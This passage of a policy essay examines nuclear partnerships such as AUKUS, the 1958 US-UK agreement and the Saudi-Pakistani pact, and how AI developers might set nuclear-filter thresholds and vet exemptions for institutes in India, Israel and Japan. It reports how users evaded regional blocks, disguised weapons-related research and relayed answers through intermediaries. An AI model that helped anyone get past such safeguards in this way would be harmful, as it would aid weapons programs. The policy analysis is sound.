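Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, warned soon after the announcement that other countries might follow Australia's example, according to PINA's *IAEA chief* (2021). Brazil is developing its own nuclear submarine, and an InDepthNews article argues that whatever Australia and Brazil negotiate will affect later applicants, potentially including Japan and South Korea. The article adds that the AUKUS partners at first claimed the authority to set the standard themselves and gave way only under international criticism.

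China regularly raises AUKUS at the IAEA's board. Britain answered for all three partners in September, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026). It called China's agenda item politically motivated and argued that the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty foresaw naval reactors, and that the treaty allows transfers of uranium at any enrichment level if they are not for weapons and respect IAEA safeguards obligations. Once Australia and the agency's staff agree on an arrangement, it will go to the board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the board gets to vote. The European Union has been milder than China, and EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (2025) welcomes Australia's reporting to the agency.

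The partners seem to be right about the law, but the worry about precedent would remain even if Australia behaved perfectly. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build naval reactors one day. A country that enriches its own uranium could cite a submarine program to justify needing highly enriched material, then ask to take that material out of routine inspection. Australia's terms rule this out because they give it finished fuel and bar it from making its own. The precedent is reassuring only if later countries accept similar terms, and no rule obliges them to.

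### The 1958 agreement on nuclear weapons

Britain and the United States cooperate much more extensively with each other under their Mutual Defence Agreement of 3 July 1958, which covers nuclear weapons as well as submarine reactors. Congress had cut off nuclear cooperation in 1946, even though British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project. Britain had then built atomic and hydrogen bombs on its own before the agreement.

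In 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States help an ally improve its nuclear weapons, but only if that ally had already made "substantial progress" in developing them. Britain qualified, and the two countries have since exchanged warhead designs, nuclear materials and non-nuclear weapon parts under an agreement. They removed its expiry date in 2024.

The condition resembles a rule about uplift because it limits American help to countries that could manage without it, so the help improves an existing arsenal rather than creating one. India, Pakistan and Israel might all meet that condition today, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came ten years later, prohibits such help to them. Even Britain, which builds its own warheads, is not allowed to receive complete nuclear weapons.

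Opponents of the 1958 agreement argue that helping Britain modernize its warheads conflicts with the duty to negotiate disarmament. The two governments say their cooperation is consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agreement shows that a government can openly give substantial help to another state's nuclear weapons program while treating that help as lawful.

France received American help less formally. From the early 1970s, American officials secretly listened to French weapon designers describe their plans and told them whether they were on the right track. An AI model could help an expert team in the same way, by rejecting bad ideas without supplying good ones. A test that counts only the instructions a model provides would miss much of that help.

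### Defense trade without licenses

AUKUS has also changed ordinary arms exports. Since September 2024, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to trade many American defense items without a State Department license. The Commerce Department had already dropped most of its license requirements for Britain and Australia that April. (These exemptions concern export licenses and do not relax the filters on any AI model.)

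Even under AUKUS, technologies on a State Department list still need an export license, and a separate law protects secret information about warheads and naval reactors. In a side understanding to the 2024 treaty, the partners say they intend to use export exemptions where they can, so that reactor information and equipment reach the people who need them.

Nobody may share anything the treaty covers with citizens of a fourth country unless all three AUKUS governments agree in writing. An Indian engineer at an Australian shipyard might therefore be allowed to work on the hull but not to see the reactor plans. Computers that handle classified reactor information must meet the American naval reactor program's requirements. An Australian engineer who pasted such information into a commercial chatbot would almost certainly break these rules.

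### Reactor help is close to weapons help

Most of what a submarine crew needs to know about its reactor is useless for making a bomb. But submarine and weapons programmes overlap in their use of enriched uranium and their need for people who can handle nuclear material and calculate how it behaves. An AI developer whose filters blocked every question in these areas would hinder Australian engineers doing lawful work, while one that allowed them all might help a latent state train people it could later move to weapons work.

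The AUKUS treaty offers one way to separate naval reactors from nuclear weapons. It lets the partners share reactor information but excludes information important to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants, which can produce or help produce weapons material. US export rules also treat naval reactors separately from nuclear explosives. US policy is to refuse American participation in a foreign naval reactor project unless Washington and the other government have a specific cooperation agreement.

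This separation works less well for India, whose ballistic-missile submarines are nuclear-powered and carry nuclear weapons. A model that helped India build a quieter or more reliable reactor would strengthen its arsenal even if it gave no help with warheads. The same help to Australia would improve a conventionally armed submarine. A threshold that covers only weapons design would exclude both cases, which is reasonable for Australia but doubtful for India.

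### One partnership, different permissions

Giving all AUKUS members the same access to a developer's AI for nuclear work would be a mistake. The United States is allowed to help Britain with warheads, but neither country is allowed to help Australia get one. Both repeated in the UK government's *Nuclear safeguards AUKUS statement to the IAEA Board of Governors September 2025* (2025) that they would not.

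AUKUS will also make Australia somewhat more capable of building a nuclear weapon. Australia has no enrichment or reprocessing plant that could supply a weapons program, but by the 2030s it should have trained nuclear staff and weapons-grade uranium sealed inside its submarines. The danger is remote, because breaking open a reactor to get the uranium would wreck a very expensive submarine and probably end the American alliance. Still, an assessment of Australia made in 2026 will need updating once the submarines arrive.

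AI companies' thresholds do not mention programs that governments have agreed to permit. Read literally, Anthropic's 2025 wording on "moderately resourced state programs" could have covered British warhead work that the American government was supporting. In a joint warhead project, California's SB 53 could exclude risks from the American half because it is lawful federal activity, but include risks from the British half.

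Developers probably never meant to treat the British program like North Korea's. But if they make an unwritten exception for Britain, outsiders cannot tell whether it also covers Israel, an American partner without such an agreement. Even if every British use were lawful, a model that could help British warhead designers would still need strong protections, because it might help Pakistani ones too.

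### South Korea's submarines

South Korea, whose public strongly favors nuclear weapons, would be a harder case than Australia. When the United States approved South Korea's submarine plan in November 2025, it also said it would work with Seoul to find fuel. Australia's treaty bars it from enriching uranium for its submarines, while Seoul wants both submarines and an enrichment industry. If both plans go ahead, outsiders will want to know that no enriched uranium goes missing between the enrichment plants and the submarines.

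Rauf (2026) writes that South Korea must report its submarine plans to the IAEA even at an early stage. In February he saw no sign that it had officially done so. The agreement was only a few months old, and Seoul still had time to negotiate terms as strict as Australia's. Until it does, a developer should not assume that American approval of the submarines brings the same controls as AUKUS.

### The Saudi-Pakistani pact

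On 17 September 2025, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan signed a mutual defense agreement. According to their joint statement, aggression against either country counts as aggression against both. The two governments did not publish the full text, so outsiders do not know whether the agreement covers nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister first suggested that his country's capabilities would be available to Saudi Arabia, then said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar".

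Saudi Arabia has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it may not receive nuclear weapons or control over them. Pakistan has not joined, so the treaty does not stop it from offering them. If Pakistan kept control of weapons it stationed on Saudi soil, the two governments could point to the American bombs in Germany as a precedent. There is no public evidence that they plan to do this.

Saudi Arabia, also an important American partner, wants nuclear power. It announced a civil nuclear deal with the United States in July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IAEA Calls US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement ‘Satisfactory’* (2026). The deal still needs to go through Congress. nuclear-news' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal ‘very satisfactory’* (2026) reports that it does not require the Additional Protocol or bar Saudi Arabia from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel. IAEA chief Rafael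 Grossi considers the inspection terms "very satisfactory", but nonproliferation experts have criticized the lack of a ban on enrichment and reprocessing.

The Saudi-Pakistani defense pact matters for AI because a trusted customer's partners may be able to use what it buys. The US Commerce Department authorized the sale of advanced chips to the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, with security and reporting conditions. A Pakistani weapons laboratory that could not get a license for such chips might try to rent computers in Saudi Arabia instead, and the pact could make it more awkward for Saudi Arabia to refuse. American officials would have to rely on the nuclear end-use rule and on what the data center's operator told them.

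The table compares the four partnerships.

| Partnership | Nuclear status of the members | What they share | Help with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-UK agreement, 1958 | Both are recognized nuclear-weapon states | Warhead designs, materials, reactor technology | Yes, lawfully |
| AUKUS naval treaty, 2024 | Two recognized nuclear-weapon states and Australia, which has none | Reactor information now, sealed reactors later | Forbidden |
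| US-South Korea submarine plan, 2025 | One recognized nuclear-weapon state and one latent state | American support for submarines and their fuel; full terms not settled at the start | Forbidden by the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Saudi-Pakistani pact, 2025 | One non-NPT nuclear state and one treaty member without weapons | A promise of mutual defense; text not published | Unknown; Saudi Arabia may not receive any |

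### The case that AUKUS changes little

AUKUS has had little visible effect on who can use frontier models. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organizations in Britain and Australia, but also to organizations in India and Switzerland, which are outside the pact. The American order of June 2026 also cut off Britain and Australia, despite their trade exemptions. Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models through its own dealings with the companies, not through AUKUS.

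It is unclear whether the AUKUS or Five Eyes governments have any arrangement on access to frontier models. The 2024 treaty covers reactors, so such an arrangement would not belong in it. In September, Britain and the United States announced a defense partnership on AI and autonomy. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes its goal as trusted systems that both militaries can use, but the partnership does not include Australia. Shephard's *Five years on* lists payloads, combat systems and electronic warfare as the expected next priorities of Pillar 2. If a private arrangement on models existed in June, it did not keep them available.

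The skeptics are mostly right that AUKUS changes little about commercial access. It matters more for classified work, where ordinary accounts are of no use. It gives the partners cleared staff, approved computers and a legal way to share reactor information, all of which they would need before installing a model for submarine engineers. The 1958 agreement does the same for British and American warhead scientists.

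The treaty's drafters may not have anticipated a model trained on the partners' reactor data. The treaty also restricts information derived from what the partners share, so it would probably cover much of the model's output. Australia could not use that output for weapons research or show it to an engineer from a fourth country without its partners' consent. It would also have to keep the secret parts from IAEA inspectors.

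## Possible rules for the states in between

Suppose a civilian nuclear institute asks an AI developer for an exemption because the model's filters keep blocking its work on reactors. The developer could refuse such requests from every country, or it could decide based on the country's treaty status, the country's alliances, or what the institute does. The answer for an institute in India, Pakistan or Israel depends heavily on which rule the developer follows.

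The same rules can determine which countries' weapons programs a developer considers when it tests a model against a threshold. For example, a developer that based its rule on alliances might count help to Iran's program but not help to Israel's arsenal.

### Count every program alike

Under one possible rule, a developer tests whether a new model would substantially help any state's weapons program, whether American, Indian or North Korean. If it would, the developer applies the same filters to every user, without exemptions. The developer needs a good estimate of how much the model would help but no information about countries, and can decide alone. Institutes in India, Pakistan, Israel, Japan and Australia would all get the filtered model. Sanctions would still keep the model out of Iran.

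The rule's main attraction is that it doesn't require developers to know who their customers are, and often they don't know. A filter that applies to everyone still works if a Pakistani enrichment engineer signs up as a textile exporter, or if a trusted government later decides to seek a bomb. The developer also never has to explain to one government why it trusts another more.

But filters this broad block a lot of legitimate work, as biologists have already found. Anthropic points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. In the nuclear field, broad filters could hinder engineers who study reactor accidents, and perhaps IAEA inspectors. The rule is also unlikely to treat everyone alike, because American developers would probably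 exempt their own government. Anthropic already serves cleared US users without the usual filters.

Treating all states equally makes more sense for thresholds than for exemptions. A developer can count every state's program when it judges how dangerous a model is, and decide separately who gets an exemption.

### Follow treaty status

A developer that followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty would look up whether a country is a recognized nuclear-weapon state, a member without nuclear weapons, or a non-member. It would then check whether the IAEA's board has found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. Only civilian institutes in member countries with a clean record could get exemptions. All the information is public, and the developer would only have to look up decisions that governments and the IAEA's board had already made.

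Japan and Australia would pass. India, Pakistan and Israel would fail because they never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran would fail because the IAEA board found in June 2025 that it was not complying with its safeguards obligations. A month earlier it would probably have passed, even though it was already enriching uranium to 60%.

A rule based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is easier to defend abroad than a list drawn up by a company in San Francisco, because almost every government has accepted the treaty. The rule also rewards countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons, partly in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Pakistan would have no grounds to complain that India had received another special exception.

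Indian officials would object to being treated like Pakistan, because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology, and Israel would have a similar objection. These objections have some merit, but all three countries have nuclear plants that no inspector visits, which is what the treaty rule is meant to cover.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states. If a developer used treaty status to decide whose arsenals count toward a threshold, it would ignore help to Russia's arsenal but count help to India's. An American developer would not accept that result, so it would need another rule to count help to Russia and China, probably one based on alliances.

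### Follow alliance

Under this rule, the developer grants exemptions to suitable institutions in countries on a list of allies. The rule needs a definition of "ally", which the US government effectively supplies for an American company. Japan and Australia would qualify, and Iran would not. Israel has no defense treaty with the US but would probably qualify as a close partner. India would qualify only if a "Major Defense Partner" counts as an ally. Pakistan would qualify by its formal title, although few American officials would want it to.

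Allied governments can help a developer more than other governments can. They can share intelligence about a suspicious laboratory, search its offices or prosecute someone who leaks its access. Washington also has leverage over countries it protects, which it used in 1976 to get South Korea to give up a French reprocessing plant. So if a developer wrongly gives an allied institute access, the mistake is more likely to be discovered and easier to correct.

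However, an ally keeps the knowledge it has gained if the alliance ends. The United States supplied Iran's first research reactor in 1967, when the shah was a close American partner. After the shah fell in 1979, Iran still had the reactor and many of the people trained to run it. The rule also ignores latency, so Japan would get an exemption without anyone considering how quickly it could build a weapon. And a French or Korean developer that applied the same rule could exempt different countries.

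### Decide by institution and end use

The remaining option is to judge each applicant. An institution proves who it is, where it works and what it wants the model for. The developer checks the answers, exempts specific people for a specific purpose, monitors how they use the model and withdraws the exemption if something goes wrong. This requires much more information than the other rules, from the applicant and from company registers, export lists and the IAEA. The developer decides, with help from a government in sensitive cases.

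In India, a civilian institute could pass, while the Bhabha Atomic Research Center (BARC), which designs warheads, would fail. Pakistan is a harder case, even though all its operating power reactors are under IAEA safeguards and India keeps eight of its own outside them. The commission that runs Pakistan's power reactors also runs the reactors that make plutonium for its weapons, so few of the commission's engineers could show that they work only on civilian projects. Israel has the same difficulty and is more secretive about it.

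Iran would fail because of American sanctions, even for the Bushehr power plant, which inspectors have been able to visit and where an accident could harm people in several countries. Most civilian institutes in Japan and Australia would pass, but Australian submarine engineers would need a separate arrangement because their reactor information has to stay on approved computers.

Vetting is the most precise of the four rules, but it is costly and open to deception.

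The table shows whether a civilian nuclear institute in each country would get relaxed nuclear filters.

| State | Every program alike | Treaty status | Alliance | Institution and end use | Do the rules disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | No | No | Unclear; a partner without a defense treaty | Sometimes, for work on inspected plants | Yes |
| Pakistan | No | No | Yes by title, probably not in practice | Possible in principle, rarely in practice | Yes |
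| Israel | No | No | Probably | Rarely | Yes |
| Iran | No | No, since June 2025 | No | No, because of sanctions | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes | Usually | Only equal treatment refuses |
| Australia | No | Yes | Yes | Usually, for civilian work | Only equal treatment refuses |

If a developer accepts exemptions, its choice of rule matters mainly for the three non-NPT nuclear states. Israel is the most striking case because it fares well under the alliance rule and badly under the others. The rules agree on Japan, but this is a little too reassuring because treaty status and alliance both reflect what Japan has promised so far. Neither gives the developer a reason to review the exemption if Japanese policy changes, whereas an expiry date would prompt a review.

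### Exemptions that already exist

Developers already decide access by institution in biology and cybersecurity. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic says it allows a large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its chemical and biological filters. People with US Secret or Top Secret clearances can use a product called Claude Gov without those filters, on isolated government networks. Anthropic limits their number only by available capacity, although millions of people hold such clearances. A few hundred other users had exemptions at the time of the report.

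Anthropic tightened this system in November 2025. It still reviews the security of a large organization as a whole, but it now grants exemptions only to individual employees who can show they need one. It also began to consider whether the organization's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. Questions about links to a state program would fit naturally there. Anthropic pays outside firms to search criminal markets for leaked access keys from exempt organizations.

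Two public programs have since grown out of this. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional biologists access to Anthropic's models with looser biology filters, and the Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security specialists. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organizations can get that model only through these programs.

The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, are the more detailed. The program has three tiers:

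- *Defense Access* is for people who protect systems. Individuals as well as organizations can apply.
- *Red Team Access* is for teams that attack systems with permission to find their weaknesses. An organization can have up to 75 users.
- *Specialized Access* is for testing critical systems such as power grids. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government.

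OpenAI has comparable schemes for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their purpose must fit their institution's mission. They must also have someone in charge of watching for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service and takes their biosafety and security controls into account. OpenAI also limits GPT-Rosalind, its specialist life sciences model, to approved organizations.

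None of these programs is for nuclear work, and no developer appears to have announced one that is, so an institute that wanted relaxed nuclear filters today would have no program to apply to.

### Whether any foreign government has an exemption

No developer has publicly named a foreign government body with an exemption from its nuclear, chemical or biological filters. Anthropic's Risk Report mentions only American government users, but the company removed parts of the section on exemptions, citing public safety, so the report does not rule out foreign users.

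The closest known cases are in cybersecurity, where India's CERT-In and its European Union counterpart have access to Mythos models. Anthropic's cyber program also accepts applications from government red teams and has no nationality requirement for them. Anthropic has not published a list of the governments it has approved.

In biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers GPT-Rosalind to "select U.S. government and allied partners" with approved public health or biodefense missions. It names no allied agency. The international organization it names, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, develops vaccines and is not part of any government.

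OpenAI's American partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works on medical countermeasures and also designs nuclear warheads. So working on weapons does not disqualify an institution if its government is trusted and the project is separate from the weapons work. India's Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) also does civilian research and could ask for the same treatment. Its application would be weaker, because Livermore works under the government that regulates OpenAI, and because outsiders know much less about how BARC separates its projects.

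Nationality also remains a condition in some of these schemes. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* limits the model's academic plan to laboratories at US universities, though OpenAI's biodefense program accepts applicants from anywhere. VOI's *Anthropic Launches AI For Science Program* reports that citizens of Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Syria, among others, could not apply for the program's research credits. An Iranian chemist at a British university would apparently have been ineligible, whatever either was working on.

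### Cost and deception

Vetting takes time even for relatively routine cases. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest cyber tier in two days and for the middle tier in two weeks, though high demand is delaying middle-tier answers. It sets no target for the top tier. A nuclear program would probably resemble the top tier, because the reviewers would need knowledge held mostly by governments.

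Deception is harder to account for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* describes five of the report's biological cases. The users evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research. They were working scientists, and Anthropic could not tell whether they meant harm. Over 30 days, the company found about 35 separate, potentially concerning research efforts.

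None of these people had passed a vetting program, so the cases do not show that vetting fails. Identity checks would probably have exposed a false location, but they would have been less likely to expose a false purpose, because a scientist with a real laboratory can describe a weapons project as vaccine research.

According to McPhillips, a user believed to be linked to the Chinese military thought they were using a Chinese company's model, but the queries went to Claude. An exempt institute could also act as a hidden intermediary by passing on answers. Anthropic's cyber program forbids members to serve outside customers without separate approval. This rule gives Anthropic grounds to expel violators but does not make them easy to detect.

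A calculation shows why the applicant's country still matters even when a developer judges institutions one by one. Let f be the share of applicants that are fronts for a weapons program, m the share of fronts that vetting mistakenly approves, and h the share of honest applicants it approves. The share of approved applicants that are fronts is then:

fm / (fm + (1 − f)h)

Suppose, as an invented example, that vetting approves 90% of honest applicants and 20% of fronts. If 1% of a country's applicants are fronts, about one approved applicant in 450 is a front. If 20% of a country's applicants are fronts, it is about one in 19. To make the second country as safe as the first, the developer would have to approve less than 1% of fronts there instead of 20%.

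So a developer can reasonably check a Pakistani nuclear institute more closely than an Australian one without assuming that the institute is lying. But nobody knows f for any real country, and a developer that guessed f from a country's reputation would be reintroducing the alliance rule.

### A request from an Indian safety institute

A hypothetical Indian institute has 60 engineers who study what happens when a reactor loses its cooling. They work in an ordinary office building, and their current project is on the power reactors at Narora, southeast of Delhi. The institute asks an AI developer to relax the nuclear filters on a model that runs on the developer's servers.

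The developer should first ask which questions the model has refused. Anthropic's nuclear filter targets weapons questions and raised no false alarms in its early test, so the engineers may not need an exemption for most of their work. If the blocked questions are few, the developer could adjust the filter for everyone and avoid deciding whether to grant an exemption.

If an exemption still seems necessary, the developer checks the institute's identity and can ask for a registration number, proof that the applicant may act for the institute, and the names of the owners. It also has to check the US Entity List and find out whether the model's answers would count as reactor assistance that needs US permission. Ownership is hard to use as a test because India's Department of Atomic Energy oversees both BARC and the company that runs the power reactors. Refusing every applicant under the department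 would exclude most of India's civilian nuclear industry.

The site is easier to check because India presented a plan in 2006 to separate its civilian and military plants. The two Narora reactors are among the 14 that India had opened to inspectors by 2014, and they appear on a public list attached to its agreement with the IAEA. India alone decides whether later reactors count as civilian.

That list has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, under the plan, a plant is civilian if India itself decides that it is not relevant to the weapons program, so the list shows which plants inspectors can visit but does not prove that all the others are military. Second, inspected and uninspected reactors can share a site. At Tarapur, north of Mumbai, inspectors visit two of the four reactors, and the same company runs all four.

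Second, the list covers places with nuclear material or equipment, and an office of engineers has neither. The plan also names nine research bodies as civilian, including a cancer center, but the imaginary institute is not among them. The developer therefore has to rely on the institute's address, its budget and the reactors it studies. If the office were inside BARC's complex, the developer should refuse, because India's plan keeps a plant off the civilian list if it is inside a larger complex with a military role, even when the plant does no military work.

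The stated purpose, preventing accidents at Narora, is good. The developer could let the model answer questions about cooling failures and keep its filters on for enrichment, reprocessing and anything about explosives. But a better accident study for Narora would also be useful at Kaiga, on India's west coast, where the reactors have much the same design and are outside IAEA safeguards.

If the study also helped Kaiga run with fewer breakdowns, it could slightly increase the amount of plutonium available to India's military. The developer should probably accept this, because the effect on the arsenal would be small and a serious accident at either plant could harm a great many people.

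Staff overlap is the weakest point in the application. BARC runs the school that trains many of the department's scientists, and people can move between its laboratories and civilian bodies. The developer could exempt, say, 15 named engineers instead of all 60, and require notice when one of them changes jobs. The institute could promise that none of them works on weapons, but the developer could hardly verify that, since the names of India's weapons scientists are mostly secret.

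Monitoring is a partial check. If the engineers suddenly began asking about subjects outside the project, their questions would appear in the prompts and answers that Anthropic normally keeps for 30 days, though engineers who wanted to hide something could ask another model. The Indian government might not want an American company to store its reactor questions at all. Anthropic plans to let customers keep this data on systems they control while automated checks run on it. That might satisfy India, but Anthropic would then depend more on the institute's cooperation if it needed to investigate.

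The terms would also have to cover withdrawal of the exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to end access under their existing programs. For a nuclear exemption, the developer should list the main grounds in advance, such as a false statement, a transfer of staff to BARC without notice, or a new Indian nuclear test. To ease India's worry about sudden cut-offs, the developer could promise to let the institute keep the ordinary, filtered model if it lost the exemption, as long as American law allowed it.

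On these facts, the developer should grant limited access for one year, because the engineers study inspected reactors, the model stays on the developer's servers, and India learned how to make weapons long ago without AI. If the developer is wrong about two or three of the engineers, the damage is probably small.

### The same request from Israel and Japan

The request would probably fail in Israel, despite the country's close relations with the United States. Israel has no nuclear power plants, so a safety institute there would have much less to study. Inspectors visit a small research reactor at Soreq, near Tel Aviv, but not the Dimona site, and the same government commission runs both. Israel has published nothing like India's separation plan, so an applicant there would struggle to show what its staff do not work on. A request for medical research with no link to the commission would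 be much easier to approve.

A Japanese institute's application would be the easiest to approve. All of Japan's nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards, and the country has no known weapons program for staff to move to. The developer could approve more people for a longer period. It should still leave the filters on for reprocessing and enrichment, because those skills would matter most if Japan changed its policy. It should also review the exemption if such a change seemed likely.

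| Check | India | Israel | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Clear, but shares a parent department with BARC | Clear, but probably shares a parent commission with Dimona | Clear |
| Site | The reactors it studies are on a public list | One inspected research reactor; no published separation | Everything declared is inspected |
| Purpose | Strong; results would also help uninspected reactors | Weak; no power reactors | Strong |
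| Staff overlap | Likely, and hard to verify | Likely, and secret | No known weapons staff |
| Monitoring | Possible; India may resist storage abroad | Possible; secrecy makes it unlikely | Possible |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Undeclared transfers, a nuclear test | Not reached | A change in nuclear policy, blocked inspections |
| Answer | A limited yes for one year | No | A broader yes, with reprocessing and enrichment excluded |

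The developer would be trusting Japan more than India despite Japan's latency, because its inspection record makes a secret program less likely.

### Whether any such rule copies American foreign policy

A Pakistani or Iranian critic could say that this vetting is an elaborate way of serving America's friends. A good deal of evidence supports that view. Claude Gov is open only to people with American clearances. The US government helps review the top tier of Anthropic's cyber program, and Anthropic wrote in August that it was setting up life-sciences access to its Mythos models "in partnership with the US government". OpenAI's biodefense offer to governments goes to the United States and its allies.

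*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that much of the world depends on the whims of the US government for access to the strongest AI, as the order of June 2026 showed. If progress is fast and the gap between the best models and cheaper ones grows, American security agencies will have more reason to restrict access to the best models. US allies may then lobby for tiers of access that favor their own agencies. A developer's careful judgment about an Indian institute would then have little effect if officials in Washington disagreed.

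American law limits what a developer can approve but leaves some decisions to the developer. An Israeli nuclear institute would do worse than an Indian one if judged by its plants and staff, even though Israel has been close to Washington for much longer. A developer can also use evidence that does not come from the US government, such as the IAEA's inspection findings and India's list of civilian plants. If the developer publishes its criteria, a rejected applicant can see which check it failed and try to fix the problem, whereas a country rejected for not being an ally can do much less.

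A developer that ignored Washington would not be neutral either. If it exempted a Pakistani nuclear laboratory against American advice, it would be making its own foreign policy, with less access to intelligence than a government has and no accountability to voters.

Outsiders could test how far the objection holds by comparing a developer's approvals with a list of American allies. If a nuclear access program ran for two years without rejecting an ally or approving anyone else, the critics would be right about it. The test would require the developer to disclose at least the countries and types of institution it had approved and rejected. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes that information for its existing programs.
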